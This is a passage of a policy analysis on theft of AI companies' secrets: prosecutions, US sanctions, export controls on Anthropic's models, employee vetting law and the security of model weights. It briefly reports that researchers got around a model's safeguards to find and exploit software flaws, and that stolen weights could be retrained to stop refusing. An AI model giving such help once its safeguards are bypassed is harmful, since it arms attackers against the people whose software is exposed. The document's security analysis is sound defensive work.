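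The sanctions therefore do not contradict Chhabria's ruling, because he had upheld the theft convictions.

The sanctions covered Zhisuan, an investment company and three partnerships connected with the investment company, including two MiraclePlus funds. The Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) blocked all of the three partnerships' property under US jurisdiction and prohibited all transactions with them except imports of goods. It also prohibited bank transfers and currency trades involving the partnerships wherever US law applies. The Office issued a temporary licence for winding down existing business.

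The evidence against Zhisuan is reasonably good. Ding was its chief executive when he uploaded more of Google's files in December 2023, and he had been promoting the company by advertising his knowledge of Google's systems. It is less certain whether Zhisuan ever used the files. The defence said it had not, and the jury could convict Ding of theft without deciding whether it had.

The public case against MiraclePlus is weaker. The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for an ownership stake, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026). IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported that Ding had told the incubator about his experience with Google's technology when he applied. An investor can legitimately back someone because he used to work at Google. MiraclePlus could have known it was benefiting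 from a theft only if it knew that Ding had also taken files, and neither point establishes that. No court has convicted the incubator of a crime.

China's commerce ministry said the sanctions severely harmed Chinese businesses and promised "necessary measures" in response. It said China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

The State Department's action against Zhisuan is better founded than the Commerce Department's against Fujian Jinhua. Commerce put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List before any trial, whereas State waited until a jury had convicted Ding and a judge had upheld the theft counts. In both cases, officials could impose severe restrictions on a company without first proving in court what the company itself had done. The sanctions will not end automatically if Ding wins his appeal.

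The government had used the act only once before, in February 2026. That time, it imposed sanctions on a Russian man and two companies for dealing in trade secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). If such sanctions become common, the difficulty of proving intent to help a foreign state will matter less for foreign companies, but it will still affect how long engineers in the United States can spend in prison.

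### Apple's self-driving car project

Prosecutors had brought simpler AI cases before Ding's. Between 2018 and 2023, they charged three former employees of Apple's self-driving car project with ordinary trade-secret theft. Self-driving cars rely on AI to interpret data from cameras and other sensors, and Chinese carmakers were working on the same problem.

Xiaolang Zhang told Apple in April 2018 that he was resigning to move to China and work for Xpeng, an electric-car company. His manager became suspicious, and Apple found that Zhang had recently downloaded far more material than usual and taken equipment from a laboratory. Agents arrested him at San Jose airport that July. He pleaded guilty in 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 120 days in prison.

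A colleague reported Jizhong Chen for taking photographs in the project's work area. Prosecutors alleged that he had copied thousands of Apple files to a personal device and applied for a job at a Chinese self-driving company. Agents arrested him in January 2019, shortly before he was due to fly to China.

Weibao Wang left Apple in April 2018. According to prosecutors, he had accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese self-driving company more than four months before he told Apple he was leaving. Agents searched his home that June and found large amounts of Apple's material. He flew to China the same night. His indictment became public in May 2023, among the first cases the Disruptive Technology Strike Force announced.

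Prosecutors did not charge any of the three with economic espionage. Their new employers were competing in a commercial market, and an engineer could want to bring them something useful without thinking about the Chinese government. Chhabria's ruling suggests that an espionage charge would have been hard to prove without better evidence of a government connection.

### Google's phone chips and Iran

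In February 2026 prosecutors in San Jose charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The secrets concerned security and cryptography in mobile processors, not chips for AI data centres. Prosecutors alleged that the engineers sent files through a messaging service and photographed computer screens, and that someone opened some of the photographs in Iran.

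Guillermo Gaede had used a similar method at Intel in the 1990s. The indictment, which contains accusations rather than findings, included charges of trade-secret theft and obstruction of justice but not economic espionage. Opening a file in Iran shows that the information reached the country, but not that the Iranian government received it or that anyone intended the government to have it.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

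AI companies also accuse employees of taking secrets to competitors within the US. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential material about its Grok chatbot before leaving and had admitted taking files. Federal judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

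xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired several xAI employees to get trade secrets. Lin dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026 but gave xAI a chance to revise it. She found that xAI had described misconduct by former employees without adequately alleging that OpenAI had encouraged them or used the secrets. Prosecutors had run into a similar problem with Fujian Jinhua.

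No foreign government is involved in the dispute, or in most moves between AI companies. Engineers change jobs for money, interesting work or better colleagues. A company that watches only for links to China would miss an employee who copies files for an American rival.

Such a rival may also be best able to use them. If AI is like East German industry, where the more advanced sectors gained most from espionage, a leading American laboratory could do more with another laboratory's research notes than a new company in Shanghai with little money and few chips. The harm would still be different in kind than if a foreign military used them, which is one reason the law treats the two cases differently.

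### Allegations involving Nvidia

Most of these cases concern engineers, but in November 2026 news organisations reported an allegation by US officials that a Chinese agent had targeted the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Prosecutors have not charged the alleged agent, and the Chinese government denies the allegation. Nvidia's board said it saw no reason to believe that anyone had compromised the company's secrets. No court has tested the officials' evidence, so the reports do not establish that the person was an agent or that Nvidia lost anything. The possibility still matters for security because a chief executive knows a company's plans and can reveal them in conversation without copying a file.

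## Export controls and vetting for foreign employees of AI companies

The files that Linwei Ding took did not include model weights. The Commerce Department had no specific control on weights until January 2025, and it never enforced that control. In June 2026 the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person, including its own employees, use two of its models. The department dropped that requirement after 18 days, so AI companies still have no settled rule on which models their foreign employees may use.

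### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. As GAO explains, the rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the control on weights applied to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

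A company knows how much computing it used to train a model, so it could easily tell whether the control applied. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Engineers also learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of these models over time.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced its plan to rescind the rule. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, and the law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply. Commerce sent a replacement to the White House budget office in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

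Commerce formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which acknowledges that nobody had enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the change also deleted the control-list entry for model weights. More general export controls may still apply to weights, and stealing weights is still a crime if they are a trade secret.

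### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company offered to a much smaller group with some safeguards removed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Commerce uses these letters to tell a single company, usually in private, that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. The department had sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

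Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model to any country or to release it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. For example, a British researcher on a work visa who had helped to build Fable 5 in San Francisco would no longer be allowed to use it without a licence, but a colleague with a green card would. The ordinary deemed-export rule often treats a British citizen more leniently than a Chinese one, but the letter applied equally to both.

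Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

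The stated concern was therefore that foreign military intelligence would misuse the models, not that an employee would steal them. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, an American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could get the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. A foreign intelligence officer could do the same from abroad with an ordinary customer account. The letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees because they were foreign persons, and officials did not publicly accuse any of them of wrongdoing.

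Anthropic described the method as narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. He said officials had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said they didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments would normally review a licence application for a single engineer, so this decision, which affected every foreign user of two models, received less outside scrutiny than one person's application would.

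Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice. A billing address shows where a customer pays from but not their citizenship, and many customers reach the models through other companies' software. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone that day, including US citizens, and left its older models running. The company said it expected transparency and fairness from the government and that "this action does not adhere to those principles," according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

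Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, so on paper Anthropic's foreign staff could again use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the version designed for the public.

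On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It added software to block more requests related to cyberattacks, and warned that an older model would temporarily handle some routine coding. It also promised the government early access to future models and information about misuse. Officials did not say which of these steps persuaded them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. None of the announced steps involved vetting employees, which fits the explanation that officials were worried about what users could do with the models.

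### Is using a model an export?

The deemed-export rule applies when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable 5 user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

Commerce's past statements support this view. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it told companies that letting someone use software or computing power over the internet was not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, this applied only if the user could not download the software and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. In 2016 Commerce also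 said that merely having the opportunity to see technology does not count as a release.

The government would likely reply that access to a model can give away more than individual answers. In distillation, someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives the second model some of the first one's ability without its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay compares a model's answers to a program's object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover, although a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer one.

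This is a good interpretation of the current rule. It is a less convincing reason to leave the rule unchanged, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a program and may transfer more of value.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which a model's answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a controlled item. Suppose an engineer on a work visa tests whether an unreleased model can help someone build a chemical weapon. If it can, its answer may give her information that her employer could not legally have given her on paper. This theory fits the existing rule better, because the company clearly releases the answer to her. But it supports controls only on certain answers and tests, whereas Lutnick's letter covered whole models.

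The Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to model weights is probably a release of technology. The objection to the letter therefore applies more strongly to customers and employees who only use a model than to foreign engineers who train one and work directly with its weights.

#### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a product built on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. It also argued that the model was "informational material", which a separate economic sanctions law protects from government restrictions.

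Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The court never decided whether access is an export, so Commerce can make the same claim against another company. Kessler said at the July hearing that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

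Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access as it controls exports. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The last step recorded on The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, is the bill's referral to the Senate Banking Committee. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. Both versions will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass one of them first.

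Critics of the letter say the bill suggests that Commerce lacks the power it claimed, since Congress would not otherwise need to grant it. The bill is only modest evidence of this, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

The wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would cover many employees, although the bill's supporters mostly talk about foreign companies that rent American chips through cloud services. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located". An engineer on a work visa in San Francisco who uses a model running in a Virginia data centre seems to fit that definition. Before controlling such use, Commerce would have to determine that it could pose a serious risk to national security or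 foreign policy.

The November 2026 rule that ended the AI Diffusion Rule is more cautious about remote access. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Commerce still controls the shipment of chips, which is plainly an export. According to Wiley's alert, the rule narrows the older opinions without overturning them. The new requirement depends on where the data centre's customer has its headquarters, so it does not restrict a Chinese citizen who works for an American AI company.

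### The offer of help with vetting

A week before the letter, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. One paragraph directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The kinds of help it lists include intelligence about threats, joint exercises to test security and "assisting with personnel vetting".

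The agencies had 120 days, until early October 2026, to develop these partnerships. The memorandum does not require them to publish the results, so a company and an agency could agree on vetting without the public or the company's employees learning of it. It also does not specify whether agencies would check only foreign nationals or everyone with sensitive access, which records they would search, or how much they would tell the employer.

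Government help could be valuable because a private employer cannot search intelligence files or visa records. An intelligence agency might know, for example, that a job applicant's business partner works for a foreign security service, which a reference check would probably miss. But these records may contain little about most people, as the CIA found when it checked deemed-export applications. A lack of records therefore would not show that an applicant is honest.

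### Who the rules would affect

Published figures suggest that American AI depends heavily on people from abroad, but none gives the number of foreign persons at AI companies. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom need deemed-export licences.

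MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Just Security also reports that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. If both percentages described the same people, more than a quarter of the researchers at those conferences would be China-educated and working in the United States, so the 72 per cent figure may cover a narrower group.

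AI companies do not publish the immigration status of their research staff, so outsiders cannot tell how many people would lose access to models if the government restricted foreign persons, or how many more would if it restricted all foreign nationals.

### Bar them, vet them or leave it to the companies

#### Barring foreign staff

Administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June. The Anthropic letter had the effect of such a ban on that company's foreign staff for two weeks.

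Barring foreign nationals would spare companies from having to judge individuals. Foreign governments can put pressure on an honest employee through relatives at home, and an interviewer may not be able to predict how she would respond. Companies also cannot recall stolen model weights, so someone who thinks a single theft would be disastrous may accept serious drawbacks to make it less likely.

But past cases give this policy limited support. A bar on foreign staff would not have applied to naturalised citizens such as Dongfan Chung and Xiaoqing Zheng, and a bar on access to models would not have stopped Ding from reaching the documents he took.

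The main argument against barring foreign employees is that it would send researchers to competitors. China recruits through talent programmes such as Qiming, which also approach leading researchers with no ties to China. President Xi Jinping has set a goal of gaining an advantage in the competition for talent by 2035. A researcher who leaves an American laboratory legally takes her skills with her, as Qian Xuesen did.

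It is hard to estimate how many foreign researchers would leave the United States, even with the figures on departures during the China Initiative. Some of those barred from one kind of work would stay and do another. Britain, Canada and other allies also want to recruit them, and a move to London would harm the United States much less than a move to Beijing. Still, only a few people may know how to fix a difficult step in training a model, so even a small number of departures could matter.

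#### Vetting by access

In its July 2026 proposal, Just Security recommended that AI companies extend their technology control plans to cover models, and vet people according to how much harm their access could do:

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which is what most employees do | Confirm immigration status and compare names with government lists of restricted people |
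| Use unreleased models, or test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Also review travel, contacts, and business and financial ties involving certain countries |
| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | Also examine foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, using a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks |

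The criteria for the last group come from the government's guidelines for security clearances. The proposal also recommends that companies record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Under an ordinary control plan, companies record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

Under the proposal, some employees would still need licences. Companies may also have to exclude Chinese nationals from certain weapons-related tests of a model, because the model might produce arms-related data that the State Department would not license them to receive. The company could still let those employees use the model for other work.

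This approach puts the most effort into the few people who could do the most damage. It would have had a reasonable chance of catching someone like Ding if the company had applied the second level of checks to people with access to confidential chip designs as well as models. A review of his travel and business ties might have uncovered his work for two companies in China, although he might have lied on a questionnaire.

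Its weakness is that nobody has shown how well such reviews identify future thieves. The review of contacts is drawn from a section of the arms rules whose criteria include continuing contact with a country's nationals. Immigrants who phone their parents back home meet that criterion. If reviewers treat such contact as a warning sign, vetting by access will become vetting by nationality for the people in the second and third groups. The proposal is written for foreign persons, but its reasoning applies equally to a citizen who can copy the weights. A company that checked only its foreign staff would repeat the main gap in the deemed-export rule.

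#### Leaving it to companies

For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves how to vet foreign employees, within the deemed-export rule. They know who has access to what, and they lose money if a competitor gets their model weights. Kessler told the July hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

But a company would not suffer all the harm if a foreign military got its model, so it has too little reason to spend money on preventing that. Competition also pushes it to give researchers quick and wide access. And Commerce has not fully left the decision to companies, since it can send another letter without warning. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected at the hearing to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. The letters also make it hard for a company to plan its hiring,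 because it can't tell whether a researcher it recruits from abroad this year will be allowed to use its models next year.

### What employers may lawfully do

Companies that want to be stricter than the export rules have to consider discrimination law. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from refusing to hire people, or dismissing them, because of their citizenship status, but the ban protects only citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by national origin, which includes a person's country of birth or ancestry. It covers assignments and promotions as well as hiring, and it also protects people on work visas.

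Suppose that Lin, Zhou and Tang, the three Chinese-born engineers from the Oregon chip company example, apply to an AI company. The company can't reject Tang, a US citizen, because he was born in China. It generally can't reject Zhou, a permanent resident, for being a Chinese citizen. Lin has a work visa, so the ban on citizenship discrimination does not protect her, and the company may decline to hire anyone who needs a deemed-export licence. But if it hires British engineers who need licences and rejects Lin because she is Chinese, she may have a claim for national-origin discrimination. Some federal courts have also applied an 1866 civil-rights law to private employers that discriminate against non-citizens.

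An employer may treat people differently by citizenship if a law, a regulation or a government contract requires it. Anthropic could therefore cite Lutnick's letter as a defence while it was in force. A company that barred permanent residents from sensitive jobs on its own initiative would have no such defence, even if it wanted to protect national security.

Employers can break these laws while trying to follow the export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. Export law treats permanent residents like citizens, so the company didn't need the passports. It had also combined its export checks with the separate process of verifying that new employees may work in the United States. An AI company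 can avoid these mistakes by asking everyone the same questions about export status and keeping the answers apart from its work-permission records.

In California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He said "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

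Lyons has a point about sources, since a candidate who reads in a report that his business partner is under suspicion may warn the partner. But candidates can also use the report to correct mistakes, which are likely when an investigator has to distinguish between thousands of people who share a common Chinese name. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Xiaoxing Xi after experts saw the evidence and explained what was wrong with it.

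Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. It also suggests that Congress override the California requirements for a small set of sensitive AI jobs. Both changes would make checks easier but would leave a rejected engineer with no way to learn that an agency had confused her with someone else. People refused a security clearance usually get a written statement of the reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and a chance to appeal. Congress could require the same for AI staff if it overrides the state law.

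## What can be taken from an AI company, and which safeguards fit

How closely a company needs to check an employee depends on what she could take and what someone else could do with it. An AI company has four main things worth stealing: the weights of its models, the code and data recipes it trains them with, the designs of its chips and data centres, and the research ideas in its employees' heads.

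| Asset | What a recipient would still need | How long it keeps its value | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Chips to run them | Months, perhaps longer for an unreleased model | American Superconductor's turbine software |
| Training code and data recipes | Far more chips, and engineers who can adapt the code | Probably a year or more | DuPont's white pigment process |
| Chip and data-centre designs | A chip factory or supplier, a great deal of money and specialist staff | Probably several years | Micron's memory chips |
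| Research ideas | Chips to test them on, and experienced researchers | Until others discover or publish them | Qian Xuesen |

Only the estimate for weights rests on measurements. The other durations are rough judgements.

### Model weights

A model's weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable chips, much as Sinovel's turbines ran on American Superconductor's stolen code. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each could barely hold it. A small company could afford ten such chips, although serving millions of users would take many more. Whoever obtained the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

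A stolen AI model can have more lasting value than the Bucy report's reasoning implies. The report's reasoning is that a finished product does not teach anyone to make the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, notes that a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Unlike most finished products, a capable model can also write code and help to plan experiments.

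Stolen weights lose their value quickly because free models catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best released closed models with open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used other measures and put the usual gap at about four months. If the gap holds, a stolen copy of the best released model would stay better than any free download for three or four months.

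Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and those may be worth much more to a thief. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic published in December, says the company has three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies, adds that these companies also keep internal versions of their models without safeguards, and some that they have trained, for testing, to be more dangerous.

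Even a short lead could matter a great deal, because a state that stole a model unusually good at finding software flaws might need it for only a few weeks.

### Training code and data recipes

A data recipe specifies what material goes into training, in what proportions, and how the company filters it. With the recipe and the training code, a recipient can make new models instead of just running an old one, but only with experienced staff, as with DuPont's pigment process. Engineers write training code for their own company's machines, and they learn from practice what to do when a long training run starts to go wrong.

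Developers seem to value their recipes more than their weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Some developers may have been more worried about copyright suits than about competitors, so this is only modest evidence.

A recipient would also need enormous computing power. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A single training run costs only part of that, but a stolen recipe would be worth far more to a large Chinese developer than to a start-up like Linwei Ding's.

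### Chip and data-centre designs

Ding's files belonged mostly to this group. A chip design is of little use without a manufacturer that can make it, and US export controls already restrict the necessary equipment, as Fujian Jinhua found. Data-centre designs are easier to use, because a company can buy ordinary chips and copy how another company connects them and divides work among them.

Chips take years to develop and stay in service for years, so their designs probably stay useful longer than a model's weights. But the thief also has to wait longer to benefit. By the time a factory produces the copied chip, its original designer may have moved on to the next one, a problem East Germany's computer industry faced.

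### Research ideas

A good research idea often lets a company train an equally capable model with less computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods were one year out of date would need about 2.8 times as much computing power to match a competitor's model, or about eight times as much if they were two years out of date.

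Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such improvements have contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's own data. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would not have covered them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wants laws that regulate large developers' models to start at 10²⁵ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

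Anthropic also treats its ideas as valuable. It let METR, an independent evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up its research. But before METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

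However, a recipient needs chips as well as ideas. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many ideas give large gains only in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A recipient with few chips might test the method, see almost no benefit and drop it.

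A recipient would also have to keep up with the company's later ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research:

rate of progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. A company with the same labour as a competitor but a tenth of the computing power would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 per cent, of the competitor's speed. Even if it stole every current idea, it would then start to fall behind again. The exponents are assumptions, so the figure is only illustrative.

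Researchers also know which promising experiments failed and which problems are worth a month's work. That judgement can remain useful after any particular secret has lost its value, as Qian Xuesen's did.

### Why limits on outgoing data protect weights but not ideas

A decisive idea may fit on one page. A page of plain text takes up about three kilobytes, so a two-terabyte model is nearly 700 million times larger. Suppose a company lets no more than 100 kilobytes a second leave the network that holds its weights:

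| What someone sends | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A one-page idea | 3 kilobytes | 0.03 seconds |
| The plain text of 14,000 pages, about as many as Ding took | 42 megabytes | 7 minutes |
| The model, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 58 days |
| The model at two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 231 days |

A connection of one gigabit per second could carry the full model in under five hours without the limit. With the limit, sending the model would take more than twice the three-month lead Raschka measured. Even the compressed copy would take eight weeks, which gives security staff a reasonable chance to notice the transfer.

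The limit is practical because the model's answers are small. A 500-word answer is about three kilobytes, so this network could still send roughly 33 answers a second. A popular service needs to send many more, so its limits would have to be looser or apply separately to many groups of machines.

A limit on the network does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Companies therefore also need to control entry to their data centres, encrypt the weights and prevent anyone from copying them alone. They also need to keep the weights inside the protected network. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own machines and laptops.

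A limit on data transfer that still allows email can't stop someone from sending a page of text that explains an important idea. A researcher can also describe the idea over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that companies mainly have to rely on compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people know the whole of an important idea. For example, a team that prepares data might not need to know how another team has changed the training method.

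Like other limits on access, this slows research, a cost that the Corson panel warned about in 1982.

### RAND's security levels

AI companies and their critics often describe security on a five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. Each level is defined by the attackers it can probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals looking for easy opportunities.
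3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
4. Most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence services of major powers.
5. Those institutions' top-priority operations.

An insider may have the backing of an intelligence service, which can provide money, equipment and instructions. A company at level 3 might catch an angry engineer acting alone, the kind of threat that level addresses, but miss a recruit with that support.

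Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for ideas in 2026. They identified 44 ways to obtain ideas, many of which involve people rather than computers. The experts they consulted thought approaches through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest.

The first two levels of protection for ideas are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and an insider-risk programme. At the fourth and fifth, a company may need isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Few researchers would accept these conditions if a competitor offered the same job without them. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

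### What companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. Eleven include measures to protect model weights, and several cover insiders:

- Anthropic aims to be highly protected against most attackers once its models reach a certain level of capability. It includes its own employees and corporate espionage teams among those attackers, but not states that use new, targeted methods.
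- Microsoft promises protection against most insider threats for models it rates as high-risk, and limits who can reach the weights. For critical-risk models, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on outgoing data.
- Meta would restrict access to a core research team for high-risk models and to a small number of experts for critical-risk ones.
- Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. It recommends only level 2 for a model that gives significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and level 3 for one that substantially speeds up AI research.
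- xAI says its security is sufficient to stop a motivated attacker who is not working for a state.

These commitments focus on weights. Magic also covers its code, and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, covers "key algorithmic secrets", but most of the policies METR quotes offer little specific protection for ideas. The policies also deal more with access than with vetting. Most of the commitments are voluntary, although California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company.

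A company's promises do not show how secure it is. *Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that the leading companies are at about level 3. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit with network controls, whereas level 4 requires hardware enforcement. The essay also describes recent lapses. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. Stricter vetting of Anthropic's own foreign employees probably would not have prevented either lapse.

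Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that competition discourages companies from spending heavily on security, because a company that does so puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors do not. Google DeepMind makes a related point in its policy, where it recommends security level 4 for a model that can fully automate its AI research but says that the whole field must adopt that level.

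### Who could set a common standard

If competition is the problem, a shared requirement could help. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, examined how seven American compliance programmes, including ones for nuclear, chemical and health-care security, get companies to adopt common security standards. They described four options for AI:

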